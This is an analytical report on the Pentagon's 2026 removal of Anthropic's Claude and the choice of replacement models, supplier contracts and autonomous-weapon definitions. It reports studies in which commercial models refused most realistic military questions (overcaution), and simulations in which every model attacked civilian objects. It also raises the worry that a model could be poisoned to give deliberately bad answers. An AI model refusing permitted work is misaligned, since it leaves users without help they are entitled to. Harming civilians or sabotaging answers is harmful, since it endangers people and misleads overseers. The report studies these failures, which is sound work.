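In September an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and finished in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified portal, where staff could not build agents or use the model inside their email. For this official, at least, much of the lost time came from the model's missing connections to other tools, which a better model would not have fixed.

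### Removing it during the war with Iran

The military was using Claude in the war with Iran when the order arrived. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to summarize large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than a person could. By 17 March the department was working to install a different model, Bloomberg reported, but Stanley, its digital and AI chief, expected it to be more than a month before those operations could start switching to it.

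In peacetime a headquarters can switch off a tool for a week, train its staff on the new one and accept some slow days, but during a war the reports keep coming in. The analysts on shift are the best judges of whether an answer is right, and every hour they spend testing a replacement is time away from the operation. The safest method is to run both models on the same reports until the new one has proved reliable, but that means keeping Claude for longer and giving tired people two sets of answers to read. Errors are also more dangerous when commanders may act on them within hours.

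Units that were less dependent on Claude could move faster. On 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Janes, a defense publisher, that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, citing the department's guidance (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Only three days earlier, Stanley had said that operations in Iran would need more than a month. Maven could evidently run without Claude, but it was difficult to take Claude away from people who were using it in combat.

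The war made removal harder, but it also helped the Pentagon in court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judges weighed that against what they called a "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company, and did not have to consider how the change would burden the analysts.

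### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

Officials and anonymous sources have given accounts that may conflict about when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. On 10 September, 19 days before the deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned", that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, the BBC's Hays and Bush reported that the Pentagon had told them it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Their sources said that Claude had been in Maven as recently as the week before.

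Michael did not explain what he was counting. If Maven accounted for most of the use of Claude on classified networks, then moving Maven could account for nearly all of a 90% that measured requests, and dozens of smaller systems could still have been waiting. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% might have included some that people used heavily. Nor did he say what it takes for a system to have "transitioned". At least three things could qualify:

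- Staff can choose a new model, though some of them still use Claude.
- All requests go to the new model, while a copy of Claude stays on the network in case it fails.
- Someone has deleted Claude and every connection to it, which is what Davies's memos required.

Under the middle reading, Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right. Palantir could have moved Maven's users to other models in early summer and left Claude installed until the deadline. The timing fits, because the 29 September deadline fell in the week before the BBC's report. The department also still had 25 users trying out replacements in late May, so a complete move much before June would be surprising. But if the BBC's sources meant that analysts were still putting questions to Claude in late September, "all" was untrue when Michael said it.

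No public evidence settles which of these explanations is right. Michael had led the failed negotiations and was defending the change at a conference, so he had reason to present the migration as nearly finished. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and "in" Maven could mean either installed or in use. It seems slightly more likely that a dormant copy remained, mainly because then nobody would have been wrong.

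*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August and ran about two months late because Claude was in so many systems. The explanation is believable, but two months looks too long. The end of August was only five weeks before 5 October, and measured against Davies's April memo, the department was at most a few days late.

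The October statement is also unclear about which parts of the department it covered. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and Judge Lin cited news reports from around April that the agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the rest of the department was removing Claude. If the agency was still using Mythos in October, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude in the systems that Davies's order covered but had not stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

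| Account | What would have to be true | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, 10 September: all Maven work moved months ago | Maven's users had been sending their requests to other models since the summer | Maven's logs, with the date of the last request to Claude |
| The BBC's sources, 5 October: Claude was in Maven the week before | A copy remained on the network, whether or not anyone used it | The same logs, and the date on which Palantir deleted the model |
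| The Pentagon, 5 October: it had ceased using Anthropic's products | No component, including the National Security Agency, was using any Anthropic model | A department-wide inventory, Davies's list of exemptions and the contractors' certificates |

The department, Palantir and the cloud providers are the ones likely to hold these records, since Anthropic cannot see into the networks.

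## The trial by 25 users in five commands

While staff were removing Claude, the Pentagon was asking some of them which model they would rather use. Nearly everything public about this trial comes from one anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report The Star republished.

The official said the tests began at the start of March with 25 power users (people who already used the Pentagon's AI tools heavily) in five theater commands, each of which runs US military operations in one region. The official did not name the commands or say how many users each had. The users worked on a digital platform separate from Maven and compared models that included some from OpenAI and Google.

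The official described the trial's purpose both as seeing which models the users favored and as finding out which were most effective at supporting military operations. The models that users favored may not be the most effective ones.

### What the official disclosed

The models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got better results when they varied their prompts by model. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, but the Pentagon met less resistance to trying other models than it had feared. The official would not share metrics or interim rankings, and gave no details of the tests or the feedback on any model.

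The finding about prompts makes a fair comparison harder. If the users gave every model the prompts they had refined for Claude, the test would favor the one that behaved most like Claude. If they rewrote the prompts for each model, the results would depend partly on how well they rewrote them and how long they spent. One solution is to allow equal rewriting time for each model, but the official did not say whether the Pentagon did this.

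The lack of resistance is weak evidence that users liked the alternatives. They knew the department had decided to drop Claude, so refusing to try another model could have left them with none. It is also unclear whether the trial included Claude. If it didn't, the Pentagon could use the results to rank the possible replacements but not to measure how much it would lose by dropping Claude.

Other websites added details that the official had not given. PixelMind AI's *Inside GenAI.mil* named GenAI.mil as the platform, included xAI's Grok among the models and dated the start to 1 March, which it counted as three days after 27 February. GenAI.mil is almost certainly the wrong platform, because it is unclassified and offered only Google's Gemini until 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Work on a version of ChatGPT for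 the portal had begun only in February, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Officials told Nextgov that they did not want anyone to use the portal's models for combat.

Grok is more plausible. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) also listed xAI. The official named only OpenAI and Google but left room for other companies.

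### Preference, accuracy, reliability and fitness for lethal use

"Best model" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Measure | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| User preference | Which model would users choose? | Their choices after trying each one on their own work |
| Task accuracy | How often is the answer right? | Tasks with answers that someone has checked independently |
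| Reliability under stress | Does the accuracy hold when reports are missing or contradictory, or time is short? | The same tasks, repeated under those conditions |
| Fitness for lethal use | When an attack may follow, do the model and the people relying on it obey the law and avoid grave mistakes? | Exercises with a whole staff, legal review and enough cases to find rare errors |

Suppose a planner asks two models which of four airfields can take a loaded transport aircraft. One names the wrong airfield in ten seconds, using a runway length from an outdated report. The other takes a minute and gives the right answer in its third paragraph. Most planners would prefer the first model unless they checked the runway length.

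A preference trial can answer only the question in the table's first row. The Pentagon could have measured accuracy with the same 25 people by giving them tasks with known answers, but nothing the official said indicates that it did. Preference still matters, because staff tend to avoid software they dislike, and experienced users notice faults that an answer key doesn't cover.

Rare errors are much harder to rule out. Suppose each of the 25 users sent 40 requests and none of the 1,000 answers contained a dangerous mistake. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because a standard rule sets the 95% upper limit at three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a system handling 10,000 requests would make 30 dangerous mistakes every day if that were its daily load. The official told Bloomberg that the department did not want to make wrong decisions in targeting, but asking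 people which model they like gives very little assurance that it won't.

### How much 25 preferences can prove

The Pentagon has not published the users' choices. If, hypothetically, 15 of the 25 preferred model A and 10 preferred model B, A's share would be 60%. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares reasonably compatible with that result, would run from about 39% to 79%, so most of the people who might use the model might still prefer B.

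If the 25 users had no real preference and chose at random, as if tossing a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would turn up 42% of the time. The chance of exactly *k* heads in 25 tosses is C(25, *k*)/2²⁵, where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tosses out of 25. Adding this up for 15 or more heads gives 21%, and 15 or more tails adds another 21%. Researchers usually want this total to be below 5%. A vote of 17 to 8 gives 11% and a vote of 18 to 7 gives 4%, so one model needs at least 18 of the 25 votes to meet that standard.

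A trial this small would also miss most moderate preferences. If 60% of all power users preferred A, 18 or more users in a sample of 25 would choose it only about 15% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that preference would require about 200 users.

These figures hold only if the users judge independently, but people in the same command share missions and networks and probably swap tips. The standard correction divides the number of users by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of users in each group and ρ measures how alike their judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than those of users in different groups) to 1 (identical). With five users per command and a ρ of 0.2, the 25 users provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would count as only five, and even a unanimous vote would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because five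 tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6% of the time.

Users' opinions of a model could depend heavily on the region they cover. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on scenarios from past wars. The commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario from the post-Soviet region. Users responsible for the Middle East might therefore dislike a model for refusals that their colleagues in Europe never see.

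The users probably also knew which model they were using, since the official did not mention hiding the names. Some had expected to prefer Anthropic, and all had reason to know that their leaders wanted to get rid of it. Testing 2,500 people with the same expectations would make the result more precise but would not remove the influence of those expectations.

The official did not say how many models were in the trial. If there were three and every user chose at random, one model would get at least 11 of the 25 first choices about half the time. Fourteen first choices for one model would be enough, at the 5% threshold, to show that users do not like all three equally. But a split of 14, 11 and 0 would also meet that threshold, and it would mostly show that nobody wanted the third model. To show that one model beats another head to head, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides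 the 5% among all possible pairs, so the winner would need 19 of the 25 votes with three models and 20 with four. The official also said that different models might prove best in different situations, and testing that would divide the same 25 people into smaller groups.

A small trial is much better at finding common faults. If a fault affects one user in ten, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 users will run into it. The Pentagon could have learned a lot from the trial about what to fix and could have ruled out a model that nearly everyone disliked.

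### What military benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, so every model takes the same test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of US military rules with a benchmark of 519 multiple-choice questions, drawn from official documents on the law of war, military ethics and the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked them. One question is about the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

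Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1%, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1%. With 519 questions, scores near the top have a margin of error of about two points, so the ten best models are practically tied. Most of the models were also small or old by the spring of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the Pentagon was testing. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover long-range planning, enemy deception or uncertain sensor data.

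Li and colleagues gave newer models a harder test. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and asked each model for a plan. They scored the plans on decision quality and legal compliance. Decision quality covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of one's own troops. Legal compliance is how often the model complied with a legal limit when one applied.

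| Commercial model, early 2026 | Decision quality (0 to 1) | Legal compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 10.3% |

The grading method makes Claude's lead over GPT less certain. Three language models graded the plans using checklists designed by military lawyers, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also being tested. Gemini, the third model tested, did not grade and came last. In a check on 27 scenarios, the three graders agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time.

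In reliability tests, Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information from the scenarios, and Claude's decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74. It fell to 0.52 when they removed 60%, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% with contradictory reports. The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to rely on simple facts such as troop numbers, or to choose one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other. A user with good reports might never see these failures.

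How often a model refuses depends heavily on the questions. No model refused more than 1.7% of those in ARMOR 2025, but its reviewers had deliberately avoided violent content. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions from US Army veterans, who had looked for realistic, common requests that a model might treat as unsafe. GPT 5.2 refused 95% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60% and Claude 4.5 Opus 45%. Anthropic, which the Pentagon dropped over its restrictions, thus had the lowest refusal rate of the three. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds its own military models and benefits if the commercial ones look unsuitable. They also tested the public versions, and a military version might refuse less. To learn how often a model would refuse in practice, the Pentagon would need a random sample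 of its staff's real requests.

Knowing the rules also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. *ARMOR 2025* asked models to pick the lawful option, whereas *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes simulated conflicts in which models chose targets over several turns. Every model in the simulations attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

A fuller evaluation would start with a few hundred old tasks from each command, covering different jobs and with expert-checked answers. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper comparing EdgeRunner's own model with GPT-5, describes plans for separate tests for combat medics and for vehicle and aircraft maintenance. The Pentagon would include the installed version of Claude as a baseline, run every request several times and repeat some with missing or conflicting reports. Users would compare answers in random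 order without the models' names, while other experts checked the facts. Twenty-five users could be enough, because the precision of an accuracy score depends mainly on the number of tasks. With 400 tasks, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about three points.

For targeting, the Pentagon would also have to test the staff who use the model. It could plant errors in the model's answers during an exercise and count how many the staff caught before the simulated attack. It would also have to repeat at least the automated tests for each new version of the model. Michael told Bloomberg in May that he expected rivals to match Anthropic's best models with new releases every month or two, so a trial that started in March might already have been comparing outdated models.

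### What officials said afterwards

In September, Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no figures and did not say how many users he meant. He was probably not describing results from the trial, which ran on a different platform.

Maven's users were also probably comparing a new ChatGPT with a Claude from early in the year or before, since the department had little reason to install a newer Claude on classified networks while it was removing the product. The comparison was still useful to a department choosing among the models it could get, but it does not show that OpenAI's best model was better than Anthropic's.

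Grok's speed doesn't measure the accuracy of its answers, and a faster setting can change a model's behavior. In FitzGerald and colleagues' test, Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the veterans' questions when it answered immediately and 83% when it reasoned first.

A defense official told Nextgov in August that, for unclassified work, they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based tasks. That is one person's opinion, but the Pentagon could now use GenAI.mil to record which model thousands of people choose for each kind of unclassified task. The portal has three models, so users can get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

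Military use of OpenAI's tools had grown by October, according to 정. Some growth was likely regardless of what users thought of the tools, because Claude was no longer an option. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that month that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without operational impact, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Palantir had done much of the replacement, so he had an interest in making that claim. Checking it would require records of how quickly and accurately staff worked before and after the change.

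The official had said in May that the Pentagon might consider publishing its final evaluation, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The final evaluation came too late to determine which companies got onto the classified networks, because the Pentagon signed those agreements on 1 May, while the 25 users were still testing.

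## The suppliers that replaced Anthropic and the case for several models

xAI, OpenAI and Google had all agreed to supply models for classified networks before the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May. Each accepted "all lawful uses", but the protections around that phrase differ a good deal.

xAI came first. On 23 February, four days before the break with Anthropic, a defense official confirmed that it had signed an agreement for Grok, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not comment. One source said that OpenAI, which was also in talks, was "not close to getting a deal", yet it announced one on 27 February.

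OpenAI published part of its contract the next day, and critics soon pointed out that it protected only Americans' "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. Altman went back to Michael, and by 2 March they had agreed to add two sentences about surveillance, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed them.

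Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon's software send requests to Google's models on classified networks. During the talks, Google had proposed extra language to limit how the Pentagon used its AI, Woo reported in The Information.

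On the morning of 1 May the Pentagon named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. A few hours later Michael's office added Oracle in a post on X, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. The Pentagon's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists all eight. Most reports that give the number as seven follow the morning version.

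Not all eight companies were brought in to supply models. Amazon and Microsoft came in as providers of computing infrastructure, which is also mainly what Oracle offers. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, expected the models to come from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth why he had chosen it.

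The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available or what it would pay, and it told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalizing their contracts.

### What the new terms forbid

Anthropic wanted two bans that would apply even to legal uses. A clause in a new supplier's contract matches them only if it is a binding limit, meaning the Pentagon would break the contract by doing something otherwise legal. A clause that restates existing law adds a promise to obey rules the Pentagon already had to obey. Some companies also run their own safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain requests.

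OpenAI's amended clause on surveillance comes closest to a binding limit. It forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal data, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). An agency that bought a year of phone records and had ChatGPT profile everyone in an American city would apparently break the contract, though no statute clearly forbids the practice. The clause also omits the word "mass", so on its face it covers surveillance of even one American. In those respects it is stricter than Anthropic's restriction.

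Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, finds two weak points in the ban in OpenAI's contract. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could limit the ban to what the Pentagon thinks the law prohibits. The word "intentionally" may also exempt information about Americans that turns up during another task. The digital rights group EFF points out that the government has for years called its collection of Americans' messages incidental. An agency that analyzed a worldwide dataset to find foreigners could make the same argument under the contract.

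OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, cannot use its services without a new agreement. That restriction should apply to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' location data. US Special Operations Command, which bought access to Locate X, is probably exempt because it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency.

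The weapons clause mostly restates existing requirements. OpenAI's system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't either, whereas Anthropic's restriction would still have applied.

OpenAI says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon therefore cannot loosen the limits by changing the rules. The published wording gives this little support. It dates only one document, the department's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control has no date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means purposes that are lawful when the contract is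 performed. The unpublished parts of the contract may contain stronger language.

OpenAI relies more on safeguards it runs itself. It runs the model only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and uses classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances also work with the government. OpenAI wrote that these measures gave its deal more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. This is probably true of technical controls, since Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual.

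But the Pentagon thereby accepted from OpenAI a risk very similar to the one it had feared from Anthropic. Michael had worried about a guardrail stopping the software in the middle of a raid. A supplier that runs and updates live filters could cause that much more easily than one whose model sits on the Pentagon's network, out of the supplier's reach. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use, and no published clause settles this. Altman told employees he hoped the government would want the best models "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was relying more on the quality of the product than on a contractual right.

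Google's terms are weaker. Its contract, known only through a leak to The Information, states that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons if people do not properly oversee and control it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, believes this wording has no legal force, because it describes such uses as undesirable but doesn't make them a breach of contract. It is also unclear whether the wording would allow mass surveillance with oversight. Google also gave up "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

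The other companies have disclosed almost nothing. Oracle (2026) announced that the Pentagon could put its AI to "lawful use" and run any model on its infrastructure, and mentioned no restrictions. According to RCPmag's *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships* (2026), Amazon said it had supported the military for more than a decade, and Microsoft declined to comment.

| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Safeguards it runs itself | What remains unpublished |
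|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably a binding limit, but only on deliberate surveillance | Restates law and Pentagon policy | Filters, cloud-only service, cleared staff | Most of the contract, and what type of contract it is |
| Google | Statement of intent, probably not binding | The same | Filters, which it must adjust on request | The official text; the known clauses come from a leak |
| xAI (SpaceX) | None known | None known | None known | All terms except "all lawful use" |
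| Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection | None known | None known | None known | All terms except "lawful operational use" or similar words |

Bullock thought that OpenAI, unlike Google, had obtained a guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, but cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine it. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but Tillipman notes that by then the surveillance would already have happened.

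Michael said on a podcast in early March that he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms", Ma reported. The difference over filters suggests that he did not. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight contracts, and whether he had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than he had offered Anthropic. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI a written limit on purchased data after refusing Anthropic one, it objected less to suppliers' restrictions in general than its officials claimed.

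### Objections from staff

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Some ChatGPT users canceled their accounts, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

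OpenAI responded to criticism over surveillance with the March amendment, which did not change the weapons clause. Altman told employees at a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the quarrel "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The wording could equally show that the Pentagon would accept a written limit on surveillance when another company asked for it.

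More than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, on the day the company signed its deal with the Pentagon. Their letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), asked him to refuse all classified work because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Anthropic had been unable to see the military's use of Claude either. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the outcome "shameful".

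Google replied that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". In an internal memo, it said that it "proudly" worked with the military. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that about a thousand people had signed the letter by early May. The researcher complained that the company had never clearly told its staff about the contract.

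Former and current employees told Nolan that staff had less influence than during the Project Maven protests of 2018, after years of layoffs and the closure of many internal mailing lists. Google could also cite competitors that had signed the same kind of contract. But internal objections still had some effect. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google evidently found it easier to turn down a specific weapons project than a general contract whose uses it would never see.

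### ChatGPT and Grok on the unclassified portal

GenAI.mil is separate from the classified agreements. On 31 August ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there, with approval for Impact Level 5. The department had counted 1.3 million users by 1 May and reported 1.7 million for the August launch, out of a workforce of about three million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In late September the department's top AI official said that more than two million people had used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These numbers show that people open the tools, but they don't measure how well the tools work. Warren complained that the Pentagon's May announcement cited only usage figures as evidence of success.

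Officials want to keep the portal's models out of combat, but this seems to be a preference rather than a rule, because the Pentagon insists on its right to any lawful use. According to Nextgov, OpenAI also has a practical reason to keep ChatGPT out of combat, where it would need too much computing power and too good a connection. Officials proposed tasks such as drafting transport requirements and reconciling maintenance records.

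Turning a contract into a working tool can take months. The Pentagon signed an agreement to bring Grok to its GenAI.mil portal around December 2025, and users got it more than eight months later. ChatGPT took nearly seven months from the start of work. Engineers have to find computing capacity, assemble data and satisfy two security agencies, a process that a former defense official called "arduous". A company's place on the 1 May list therefore did not mean that the military could already switch to it in an emergency.

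### When several suppliers help

An organization depends on one supplier if losing it would interrupt important work for longer than the organization can tolerate. How quickly staff can switch and what they can still do in the meantime matter more than the number of contracts. By this definition, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic in early 2026.

Michael was therefore right when he said on 1 May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". By September, Maven's users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok, so the department had at least two models in its main classified system, which protected it against some failures more than others.

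If a supplier withdraws, staff can carry on with a second model they have already tested. Identical contract terms weaken this protection because they give several suppliers the same reason to leave. A scandal over one company's surveillance work, for example, could set off protests at others whose contracts permit the same work. Two models may also fail together if they run on the same company's cloud. The best protection is an open model that the Pentagon can copy and run without the supplier. Michael said the May agreements included open-source suppliers for the first time.

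However, the Pentagon removed Claude by choice, even though Anthropic had offered to keep supplying it. The new suppliers gave the department bargaining power, since it no longer had to accept one company's terms or go without. Warren quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give up its reservations.

Having several suppliers also does little good if every change of model means rebuilding the software around it, as Palantir had to do with parts of Maven. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design in which models are replaceable parts. Government-owned software selects the model for each task, applies the rules on use, keeps the logs and requires a person to approve any action with serious consequences. Each model's output goes into a common format. The design also includes a plan for working when no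 suitable model is available. A buyer would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier "changes policy, withdraws service, or fails certification".

This is sensible engineering, but Wei and Shu have not tested it, and they are promoting their own system, whose workings they keep secret. A common format also would not catch every error, since a wrong map coordinate can still be correctly formatted.

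They also want the military to control when a model changes and what it refuses, which produces an awkward ranking of the suppliers. The Pentagon already decided when to install new versions of Claude, and Google has promised to adjust its filters on request. But OpenAI, which the Pentagon turned to when it broke with Anthropic, keeps control of its own filters.

Using several models helps least with a fault they all share, because an analyst who compared their answers would find that they agreed. Suppose three models each answer 5% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question in 8,000. But if all three get the same 1% of questions wrong, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken sources, they will all be wrong on at least one question in 100, or about 80 times as often.

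In Li and colleagues' tests on past wars, the models seldom asked for clarification when reports were poor, which suggests that shared faults are common. Having several suppliers helps more when only one model has a fault. Michael told the podcast that he feared a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it deliberately gave bad answers. Regularly giving that model and a rival's the same tasks and comparing their answers could expose this.

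Identical terms can themselves create a shared fault. If every supplier must permit whatever government lawyers consider lawful, and adjust its filters to match, one legal mistake affects all the models at once. A supplier with different limits might object, which the Pentagon would see as interference but which would also make the system more resilient by adding an independent check.

The remaining danger is that a model falls behind its competitors. Having several suppliers clearly helps here, because the department can move work to the best available model. Removing a model can leave it with a worse best option, and the model the Pentagon was removing scored highest on the tests that Li and colleagues ran in early 2026.

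Claude could have remained as a backup for most of the work it did, such as summarizing intelligence reports, because neither of Anthropic's restrictions applied to that work. The department had also signed xAI before it broke with Anthropic, so it could add suppliers without removing one. Keeping Claude would have had drawbacks. Officers would have had to remember which jobs it may not do, which the Pentagon could argue makes it an unreliable backup, and the department would have had to pay to test and maintain another model.

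Officials seemed reluctant to give up Anthropic's newest work. Martin reported that on the day of the May announcement, Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk but called its Mythos model, known for its capabilities in cyber operations, "a separate national security moment". The National Security Agency was reportedly already using the model.

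## Autonomous weapons, AI-assisted targeting and what the dispute brought to light

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, yet Claude was part of the software that helped the military choose targets in Iran. The restriction did not cover that use, because an officer still had to approve each target. The Pentagon's rules similarly distinguish a weapon that picks its target from a program that suggests one.

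### What makes a weapon autonomous

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has the same core definition. A commander may have set the area, hours and type of target beforehand, but the weapon chooses the specific target, such as a particular truck, and attacks it.

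A supervised weapon also picks its own targets, so the directive counts it as autonomous even though an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it may steer itself, track the target and choose the moment to fire.

A drone that follows a set route flies by itself but does not choose targets. If it is unarmed, the directive does not apply to it. If it carries a bomb to coordinates an officer chose, it is semi-autonomous, even if nobody touches the controls for hours. Decision support is software that sorts information or proposes options, including targets, while a person makes the decision.

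| System | Who picks the target | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's restriction, if Claude were the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone on a set route | Nobody | Does not apply | Permits it |
| Missile sent to coordinates an officer chose | The officer | Semi-autonomous; no special senior review | Permits it |
| Supervised gun that shoots down incoming missiles | The weapon, though an operator can stop it | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review | Unclear |
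| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognizes | The weapon | Autonomous; needs senior approval | Forbids it |
| Program that proposes buildings to strike | The officer who accepts the proposal | Does not apply, because the program is not a weapon | Permits it |

The same weapon can fit more than one category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as a supervised weapon. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, which makes it semi-autonomous in practice. Its category depends on its settings and the orders for its use. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model, as Anthropic could not, could not tell whether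 someone had changed them.

The term "specific target group" is also ambiguous. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical case of a commander who sends a drone swarm against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks in the area, it is no longer clear that a person selected them.

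Fully autonomous weapons are also older than language models. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without any contact with an operator.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

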